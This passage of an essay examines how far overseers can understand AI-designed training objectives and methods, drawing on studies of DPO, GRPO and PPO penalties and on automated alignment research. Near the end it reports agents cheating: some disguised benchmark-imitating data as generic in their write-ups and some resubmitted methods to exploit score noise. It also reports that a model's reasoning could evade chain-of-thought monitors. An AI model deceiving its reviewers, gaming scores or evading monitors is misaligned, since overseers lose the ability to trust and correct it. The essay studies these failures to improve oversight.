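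Here *f* is an expert's share of the tokens, τ is a small minimum share, *c* is a constant, and *H* is the entropy of the router's average probabilities, which is highest when all experts are equally likely. Sakana AI presents the term as a safety net for neglected experts.

The new loss differs from the standard one only in this term, so comparing them tests the term as a whole but doesn't show which part is responsible for any difference in results. The share *f* has no gradient because it comes from counting the router's choices, so training can lower the term only through *H*, by making the router's probabilities more even. In effect, the term is an entropy bonus that switches on when some expert falls below the minimum. An ablation that keeps the bonus on all the time would test whether the switch matters.

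In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a similar system, to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. These algorithms play against themselves, keep a running total of how much better each alternative action would have done (its regret), and choose actions with high regret more often. One of the discovered variants, VAD-CFR, discounts old regrets faster when they fluctuate strongly, and leaves early rounds out of its final average strategy. Both rules have plausible explanations, since unstable regrets soon become outdated and early play is poor, but a good result for the whole algorithm does not show how much each rule contributed. That can be tested by switching off each rule separately, which takes far less compute in these games than with a language model.

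### What the better explanations share

| Objective | Main explanation | Time after publication | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baikal | Limits confidence | Same paper | Label smoothing with the same target |
| DQNReg | Lowers value estimates | Same paper | Whether better exploration explains the gain |
| LPO | Rollback and cautious optimism | Same paper | Each feature on its own |
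| Lion | Limits the size of the weights | 8 months | Whether the limit improves results |
| GRPO | Maximizes arcsin √*p* | 20 months | Whether this beats maximizing *p* |

The explanations that accompanied the objectives mostly concern why they perform well, while the later derivations concern what they optimize. Both are useful, but readers can easily mistake a proof of what an algorithm optimizes for an explanation of why it performs well.

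The most convincing work on LPO and Lion began by shortening the algorithm and checking that it still performed as well. Shortening removes parts that would otherwise be given their own explanations, as the unused quantile was in the top-scoring loss of the GPT-4 search. The theory of Lion and the derivation for GRPO also led to claims about algorithms other than the ones the researchers started from, and other people can check those claims.

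These explanations did not require a rationale from the search, though one might have saved time by suggesting which mechanism to test first. But a rationale can also distract. Advantages like GRPO's are usually justified as a way to make updates less noisy, and that justification probably drew attention away from how they change the objective.

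## What reading a loss does and does not tell an overseer

People may mean different things when they call a training objective "interpretable". They could read Lion's code, for example, months before anyone knew what problem it solves. The table separates three levels of understanding, with GRPO as the example.

| Grade | What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legible code | Restate correctly what each line calculates | "It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards" |
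| Known mathematics | State the loss's slopes, its minimum or the quantity it optimizes | GRPO maximizes arcsin √*p* |
| Foreseeable behaviour | Say in advance how a model trained with it will act | Whether the model's answers will get longer |

Anyone who can program can reach the first grade by reading, and the second usually takes some algebra. The trained model's behaviour also depends on the data, the training recipe and the model itself, none of which appear in the loss. An overseer who has to approve a training run mostly needs to know how the trained model will behave.

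### The case for legible objectives

The best evidence for legible objectives comes from *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, in which Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared five ways of producing part of a reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. Train a neural network to do the job.
2. Train a second network of the same size to imitate the first.
3. Train a smaller network to imitate it.
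4. Search for a formula whose outputs match the network's.
5. Have OpenAI's o3-mini propose code, in the format that Lu and colleagues had used, starting from an algorithm that people designed.

The researchers applied these methods to the penalty in PPO and to several optimizers. Most searches used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or four miniature Atari games. They then tested the results on ten environments, with 16 random seeds each. They ran each search only once because of the compute it takes, so some differences between the methods may be due to chance.

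For the PPO penalty, o3-mini's proposals did worse than the networks on the tasks used in the search, but better than every other method on new tasks. For a simple optimizer with eight inputs, they did best on both sets of tasks. They also needed far fewer trial runs than training a network. Goldie and colleagues rated the proposals "good" for interpretability, the fitted formulas "medium" and all the networks "bad". If these results hold up, an overseer can sometimes require readable code without giving up performance.

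The interpretability ratings are weaker evidence than the performance results. The researchers judged interpretability subjectively and did not test whether readers could work out what an algorithm does. They gave a high rating partly because the language model explains its proposals in plain text, but such explanations can be wrong or incomplete.

### What the explanations leave out

The study's supplement includes part of o3-mini's search for a PPO penalty, along with the winning code. As with LPO, the objective for each action is *rA* minus the penalty, where *r* is the probability ratio and *A* is the advantage.

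The winner on Ant, `log_clip_penalty_v2`, scored 0.975, compared with 0.970 for PPO. Its stated rationale is mostly about repairing a programming error in the previous version, which had come with a fuller explanation. For good actions (those with a positive advantage), the penalty is *A*(log *r* − 0.2)² once log *r* exceeds 0.2. This grows too slowly to stop the update. The slope of the objective is

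*A* × (1 − 2(log *r* − 0.2)/*r*)

and even at its lowest point, near *r* = 3.3, it is still 40% of its initial value.

The winner on the Atari games, `log_poly_clip`, has the opposite gap. It multiplies a factor that is never negative by the advantage and replaces any negative result with zero. Bad actions have a negative advantage, so it never penalizes them.

The table shows where training stops pushing an action further, for advantages of 1 and −1 (own calculation).

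| Penalty | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
| `log_clip_penalty_v2` | Never | *r* = 0.61 |
| `log_poly_clip` | *r* = 1.19 | Never |
| Formula fitted to the network for Ant | *r* = 1.13 | *r* = 0.79 |

Goldie and colleagues call the two proposals "very similar" and relate both to PPO. The proposals' names and comments also suggest this, but each proposal lacks one of PPO's two limits. The comments describe the individual lines correctly but don't mention the missing limits. Both proposals still trained good agents, so a missing limit isn't necessarily harmful. The fitted formula, which divides a chain of tanh functions by nested minima, is much harder to read but closer to PPO than either proposal.

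Another proposal in the conversation, `exp_taper_drift`, scored only 0.63. According to its rationale, the penalty increases smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1, but it actually levels off after an initial rise. Training makes a good action less likely between *r* = 1.07 and *r* = 1.28, then pushes it up again beyond that, at full strength by about 1.35. A reader could have found this before the run, but it would still be unclear whether the low score came from the missing limit at high ratios or from the very early stop at 1.07.

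### How much legibility owes to familiarity

A reader who knows PPO can understand these proposals quickly because they change only one term. Goldie and colleagues think the proposals transferred well to new tasks because they are close to PPO. In a search for a more complex optimizer, o3-mini's best proposal was very similar to Adam, the standard optimizer it started from. Later attempts to use more of the available inputs did much worse. For one update rule, the researchers had no suitable known algorithm to start from, so they left the language model out of the comparison.

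The proposals failed badly for a version of OPEN, an optimizer whose many inputs include averages of past gradients, the depth of each layer and the activity of each neuron. The prompt explained these inputs, but many proposals produced errors. The best one for Ant looks very legible, with ten numbered steps and a comment on each. It also has two serious flaws (own reading):

- It multiplies each update by 1 − *l*, where *l* is the depth of the layer. According to the prompt, *l* is 1 in the final layer, so that layer never learns.
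- It divides each update by the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001. The update includes random noise, so the weights of a completely inactive neuron can receive noise multiplied by up to ten million.

The comments describe these steps as "damping factors" and "normalization". Nobody has tested how much of the failure the two flaws explain, but a careful reader could have rejected the program without a training run.

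Language models have produced objectives that are both readable and effective mainly where a good algorithm already existed. On the feed-forward version of OPEN, neural networks did much better, so an overseer may not always have a readable alternative that works as well.

### Losses that mishandle β

Reading a loss is especially useful for settings the search never tried. Lu and colleagues ran their whole search at β = 0.05, so the search scores can't show how the losses behave at other values. The DPO loss depends only on the product βρ, but five of the seven discovered losses use ρ in some other way, and one of these omits β completely. The researchers warn that such losses can change shape when β changes, and that training may then collapse or fail to converge.

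The table shows what raising β from 0.05 to 1 does in the original code (own calculation).

| Loss | Problem in the code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LRML | The blend uses unscaled ρ | The wrong-way slope at the start disappears once β exceeds about 0.10 |
| DBAQL | The blend uses the variance of unscaled ρ | For two pairs whose βρ differs by 0.2, the logistic share falls from almost 100% to 50.5% |
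| AQL | An offset of 0.5 is on the wrong scale | The logistic share at ρ = 0 rises from 51% to 62% |
| AQFL | The blend uses a distance in unscaled ρ | If every pair has βρ = 1, the logistic share falls from 88% to 52% |
| PFL | No β | None |

The problem in AQL is minor, but the one in PFL could seriously mislead an overseer. A developer who raised β to keep the model nearer its starting point would get exactly the same training as before.

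An automatic test could find all five mistakes by doubling β and halving every ρ. This leaves βρ unchanged, so the loss should stay the same too. PADLL and CELL pass this test, and the other five losses fail. Lu and colleagues suggest enforcing the right scaling in future searches, though even the corrected LRML failed at extreme values of β.

### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

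DPO rewards only a growing gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely. The formula doesn't show which other answers become more likely instead.

*Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, studies this effect, called likelihood displacement, using one prompt per run and one-word answers. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Displacement can also be harmless. When the preferred answer was "Yes" and the other was "No", the probability that "Yes" lost went mostly to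 variants such as "yes".

A small example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. A language model represents its current state as a vector, a list of numbers, and has another vector for each word. To score a word, it multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". If these are (−2, 1) and (−3, 0), the direction is (1, 1). One step in that direction changes the scores as follows:

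| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The log-ratio difference ρ rises from 0 to 2, so DPO's loss falls as intended, but the model now usually answers "Yes". The first entry of each vector stands for agreement. "No" differs from "Never" partly in being less negative, so training on that difference moves the model towards agreement. "Yes" doesn't appear in the loss or the training pair, so a reader would have to examine the model's vectors to foresee the shift towards "Yes".

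For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's internal vectors. Let *H*₊ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and *H*₋ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

*H*₊ · *H*₋ − |*H*₊|²

and a higher score means that the model represents the two answers as more similar. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

The effect can make safety training counterproductive. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer. An overseer would therefore have needed to check the training pairs against the particular model, as well as read the loss.

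### Why GRPO favours long wrong answers

GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the objective by the number of tokens in the answer. This is plain in the formula, and its effect takes only arithmetic to work out. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct, so that its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. Each token then gets this much weight:

| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
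|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0265 | +0.00265 |
| Wrong | −0.0038 | −0.00038 |

Training discourages each token of a long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of a short one. It also favours short correct answers over long ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 13 months after GRPO was published. Answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had grown steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed to the growth. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. It kept wrong answers from growing longer and maintained performance on reasoning tests. Because it removes both divisions, comparing it with GRPO doesn't show how much each one mattered.

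They also found the division by length in all the popular open-source versions of PPO for language models that they examined, even though PPO's formula does not contain it, so the mistake predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division affects them all equally. Anyone could have read that line of code, but apparently few people considered how it affects answers of different lengths.

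A reviewer can predict a length bias from the formula, but not how large it will be or whether a particular model's answers will grow. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias does not matter very much in GRPO because correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It matters more in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. The direction of the effect also depends on how well the model is doing, since mostly correct answers push the length down and mostly wrong ones push it up.

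### Finding and repairing such effects

The length bias also supports the case for legible objectives, because once Liu and colleagues had identified the line responsible, others could examine the same mechanism. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a similar bias in another training method, where models trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeats an experiment with Dr. GRPO, the corrected version of GRPO, to check whether length bias explained its findings, and reports the same trends. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO as a "one-line-diff fix" when answers get longer but not more accurate.

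People can't delete a line from an objective stored as a neural network, but they can test it without reading it. They could give it the same advantage with answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens and compare the gradients, or run the test that doubles β and halves ρ. When an objective has only two inputs, a plot can show its slope for all relevant values. Goldie and colleagues published such plots for their PPO penalties, including those stored as networks, and a plot can reveal a missing limit just as well as algebra can. For small objectives like these, readable code mainly saves work and suggests what to test.

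Code has a larger advantage when an objective has many inputs, because tests can cover only a few of their combinations. Fitting a formula to the network also becomes impractical. Goldie and colleagues did not attempt it for two networks with memory, which had 19 and 20 inputs. They calculated that a formula covering 20 steps would need more than 380 variables. Overseers most need readable code for objectives like these, but these are also the kind that o3-mini wrote least well.

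Engineers can sometimes fix a flaw in a neural network objective by adjusting its output. If they know that it wrongly divides by length, for example, they can multiply the output by length. A more complicated flaw may require retraining the network, and then they can't be sure that the rest of its behaviour has stayed the same. If the objective is written as code, they can see exactly what they changed, but they still need a new training run to learn how the change affects the model.

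Some developers of legible objectives already combine reading with training. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write reward functions, the programs that score an agent's behaviour, from examples of expert behaviour. The paper calls this code "inherently interpretable and verifiable", but the system still trains agents with the best reward function and uses their behaviour to find cases that the function handles badly. A reward function can correctly separate expert behaviour from other behaviour and still train a poor agent. When that happens, the language model receives full expert demonstrations with the reward at each step and rewrites the function so that the reward rises steadily along them.

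## Reviewing training methods designed by AI systems

A reviewer can check every line of a ten-line loss, but AI agents now also propose whole training methods. The loss in these methods may be standard, and the new part may be how the agent builds the training data, which weights it changes or how it mixes the examples. Agents also produce these methods much faster than people can read them.

### A method with an ordinary loss

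*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, describes agents that worked on ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, chose a method, wrote a short paper about it, and submitted a program that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The search score measured what share of the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve one or more of the benchmarks scored zero.

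The agents proposed 1,601 methods. In 56% of them, the main step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and in 28% it was a preference loss such as DPO. In 63%, the agents also tried to protect the model's general abilities, for example by penalizing drift from the original model. Most of the parts were familiar, but the agents combined them in more complex ways as each run went on.

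The best method for deception shows why reviewers can no longer read only the loss and must also read the training data. The method uses the standard loss for language models, the negative log-probability of each token in the example answer. Its new part is the set of 2,000 to 2,600 examples, built mostly from answers that the model in training had generated itself. In some examples, the prompt contains a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, and the target answer corrects it. In others, the same prompt contains the true statement, and the target answer continues without a correction. The agent's rationale was that, because these prompts differ only in whether the statement is true, the model has to respond to the truth and cannot just learn to contradict any added text.

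This is a sensible idea, but the results could have another explanation. The statements come from a list of only 50 facts (own count), so the model might learn how to treat those statements without learning anything general about truth. The trained model also improved on a deception benchmark that the agents never saw, which suggests that it learned something broader, but the other kinds of example could explain that improvement. A reviewer would want to see a run without the true statements. If the rationale is right, the model from that run should start contradicting true statements. Chen and colleagues do not appear to report one.

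A human researcher working on this problem proposed much the same core idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. This researcher avoided preference losses, citing the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues had measured after DPO training. A reviewer can look up that result, but would need new training runs to check the agent's claim about truth.

### What the automated checks covered

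Before each run, one monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code to check that the method did not use benchmark data or answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. The agents could not change the paper after seeing the score.

These checks mainly cover the description, one of the five premises behind a rationale. They also stop an agent from adjusting its reasons to fit the result. Even the comparison with the code missed some gaps. The published paper on the deception method gives the number of prompts the agent used for several kinds of example, but for the final mix it refers to constants "given in the submission".

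The results are good evidence that the methods do something useful. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which a language model invents test conversations and a judge model grades the worst behaviour in each. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. However, the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

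Anthropic's summary also says that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. In the paper's appendix, scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The automatic check passed these methods because, with only 200 prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be noise, but a drop for all ten methods is hard to attribute to chance.

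To learn what made the methods work, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy with fewer options.

| What the agents could use | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unchanged public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
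| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The added term helped far more than the freedom to write new data. In the best unrestricted method, the agent altered the frozen copy, pushing its internal state away from sycophancy before using it as a teacher. This fits the view that the objective mattered more than the data, at least for this problem. But each row comes from a single search, and in a related experiment, repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than the six to nine points that separated the conditions.

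The experiment also shows which tools the agents needed to find a good method, but not which part of a given method produces its gain. People can therefore say what the successful methods have in common, though for most of them the only explanation of why they work is the agent's own, which has not been tested.

### More proposals than reviewers

Reviewing each of the 1,601 methods for one hour would take a person 40 working weeks and cost about $240,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 per problem in model use, or less than $10,000 for all ten problems (own calculation, without GPU costs).

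Ordinary software development shows how an organization may respond to such an imbalance. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
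|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Active reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on roughly three pull requests a month. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review. By April 2026, about four times as many pull requests went without a written human comment as in early 2025 (own calculation).

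He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the company may have lost little by reviewing less. They caution that this measure misses many defects. The measure would be even less reliable for training methods. Users or other developers often notice when ordinary code fails, but a flawed training method can produce a model that scores well and misbehaves only in situations that nobody tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could look compelling and still contain critical errors, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

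AI reviewers can do some of the reviewing. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They found that 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the same parts of a paper as a human panel, but made only 46% of the same specific criticisms. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer probably adds less than a first human one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the reviews had missed points that a person would likely have caught.

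In the study by Chen and colleagues, the same model was used for the agents and for the monitors that approved their code. If a mistaken belief about training led an agent to a bad method, the same belief could lead the monitor to accept it. However, these monitors mostly checked rules and descriptions, where that risk is smaller.

### What expert reviewers found

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts review agents' work much more thoroughly. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 for model use, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data have shifted away from what a model was built for. Neither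 agent was asked simply for a better training method, but the reviewers' objections would apply to such a method.

Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their conclusions did not follow from the results. In the paper on shifted data, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". GPT-4 had made a similar leap when it gave up on label smoothing after one run with faulty code. The reviewer of the paper on personas objected to its hand-picked traits and possibly circular measure.

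The agents' AI reviewers had raised many of these objections during the work, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But the serious objections were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. To be useful, an automated reviewer would therefore have to identify which problem invalidates the conclusion.

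These reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. There were also only two papers, because this kind of grading requires experts on the exact question and takes them days. Conference review takes less time but is less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

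### How a rationale can help or mislead a reviewer

Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers should mostly disregard a paper's prose. Good writing used to take effort, so it was some evidence of careful work, but AI has made it available to everyone. This is a good reason to give no credit for a polished rationale. The claim that AI makes good writing available is less convincing for current agents, since both experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues complained that the writing was hard to follow. One of them, David Africa, found that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done.

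A rationale can also help a reviewer find errors. If it doesn't match the code, as with the missing quantile in GPT-4's top-scoring loss, there may be a mistake. A reviewer can also use the text about true and false statements to decide which part of a large dataset to remove first.

But a proposal's text can also distract the reviewer from a flaw. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposals. In eight of these, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, for example by describing benchmark-imitating data as a generic pattern. None of the eight methods ranked in the top three for its problem.

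Whether rationales help on balance probably depends on the type of error. An experiment could plant errors in training programs and divide reviewers into three groups. The first would see only the code, the second would also see an accurate account of what the author intended, and the third would see the code with an account that presents the error as a good idea. Explanations help if the second group finds more errors than the first, and they also create misplaced trust if the third group finds fewer than the first. The researchers should also count false alarms and measure reviewing time, and they could give the same test to AI reviewers at little cost.

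### Rationales and monitored reasoning

AI companies also monitor a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a task. Because the model writes this text to get the task done rather than to inform a reviewer, the text may contain plans that the model would leave out of a rationale.

Chen and colleagues describe an agent that was building data in the format of a benchmark and wrote in its reasoning, "I'll make sure my description emphasizes" that the data were generic. A reviewer who had only the description would have seen the claim but not the plan behind it. Chen and colleagues found such cases with a monitor that read the agents' reasoning after each run.

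This source of evidence may be getting weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models (quoted in Gizmodo). According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less information that would reveal misbehaviour. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research.

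Even perfectly readable reasoning could show a reviewer that the rationale for a training method is faithful, but not that it is correct.

### Checks that do not rely on the rationale

The practices below produce useful evidence whether or not the stated rationale is true. The compute estimates are for a method that trains for 30 minutes on one GPU, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, and exclude scoring time.

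| Practice | Cost | Published case that it would have caught | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record predictions before the run | A few minutes of writing | The diagnosis of AV-GRPO, which treats the same scaling as a flaw in one algorithm and a strength in another | Smith, with numbers; Lange and colleagues, with falsifiable hypotheses |
| Remove the named mechanism | 1.5 GPU-hours for three runs | The "adaptive quantile" in the top-scoring loss of the GPT-4 search, which has no effect | Lange and colleagues, whose agents run ablations |
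| Repeat the training | 1 GPU-hour for two more runs | An unchanged method that an agent resubmitted, and that reached a top-three place by luck | Chen and colleagues, for the human ideas |
| Rebuild the method from the text alone | A few hours of an agent's time at about $4 an hour, plus training | The paper that described a fixed routing rule as a search guided by a language model | Chen and colleagues, for the human ideas |
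| Test behaviour outside the search score | From one more benchmark to 100 audit conversations per method | A prompt-injection method that worked on only one benchmark | Chen and colleagues |

The papers that Chen and colleagues required contain no predicted numbers, so a disappointing result can't directly contradict them. Predictions are most useful when they are about something other than the final score. For the deception method, for example, the agent could have predicted how often the model would wrongly contradict true statements with and without the paired examples.

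An agent can run the ablation automatically, but someone should check that the ablation removes only the named mechanism. For instance, leaving out the true statements also makes the dataset smaller, so other examples should replace them. Ablating all 1,601 methods would be wasteful. Running each of the ten winners three times with the mechanism and three times without it would take 30 GPU-hours in total (own calculation).

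Repeating training runs is especially important because some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score. Reporting the average of several runs would make this pointless.

Rebuilding a method from its description tests whether the description contains everything that matters. If the new version scores much lower, the original code probably depends on something the description leaves out, just as PPO depended on undocumented details. The agent that rebuilds the method must not see the code, and should preferably run on a different model, since two copies of one model may fill a gap in the description with the same guess. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they had to write code for the 30 human proposals from written descriptions.

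The most serious problems in Chen and colleagues' study appeared in tests that did not count toward the search score. When the agents could see their score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. In another experiment, agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters on ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring version closed more of the gap than the best acceptable one on nine of the ten problems, but it also refused more harmless requests. The researchers rejected it for these refusals, which they had decided in advance to measure, but they would have missed a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

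### Requiring legibility at some cost

Developers could insist on a method that people can understand even when a less legible one scores higher, mainly because tests cover only the failures that someone has anticipated. A reader who understands a method may foresee other problems, and can change one part without starting again. Accepting a less legible method could also set a precedent, a concern already raised about model reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would follow OpenAI in using an architecture that could make reasoning less readable, and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. Competition could similarly push companies toward less readable training methods.

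The opposing view is that reviewers should judge a method by its results. If a method that nobody fully understands makes a model measurably less deceptive, rejecting it leaves a more deceptive model in use. Legible methods can also fail, and readers may think they understand a method better than they do. On this view, reviewers should spend their time developing better tests.

The performance lost by requiring legible methods seems to vary a great deal. On sycophancy, limiting the agents to supervised fine-tuning, the simplest option to review, reduced the best result from 26% of the gap to 6% or less. In other cases the loss may be small. Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different points in the ranking, and the one near the middle did as well as the top-ranked one. They also found that more complex methods did not clearly score higher than simpler ones from the same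 stage of a search. A reviewer could therefore often choose the simplest of several methods that perform about equally well in the audits.

A trial on a much larger model supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by writing training data, without changing the training method. Its best dataset brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, although the agent had optimized for that audit. Chen and colleagues set the restriction to save time, but it also made the result easier to review. The dataset has about 2,400 examples, which one person could read in a 40-hour week at one minute each (own calculation).

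There is little reason to give up performance for legibility when tests measure the failure that reviewers are worried about well and a mistake is easy to reverse, as with a small research model. The case for requiring legibility is stronger when a company plans to use a method on a model that many people will rely on, because the tests are then more likely to miss something that matters. Even then, reviewers should trust a readable explanation only as far as ablations and repeated runs support it.
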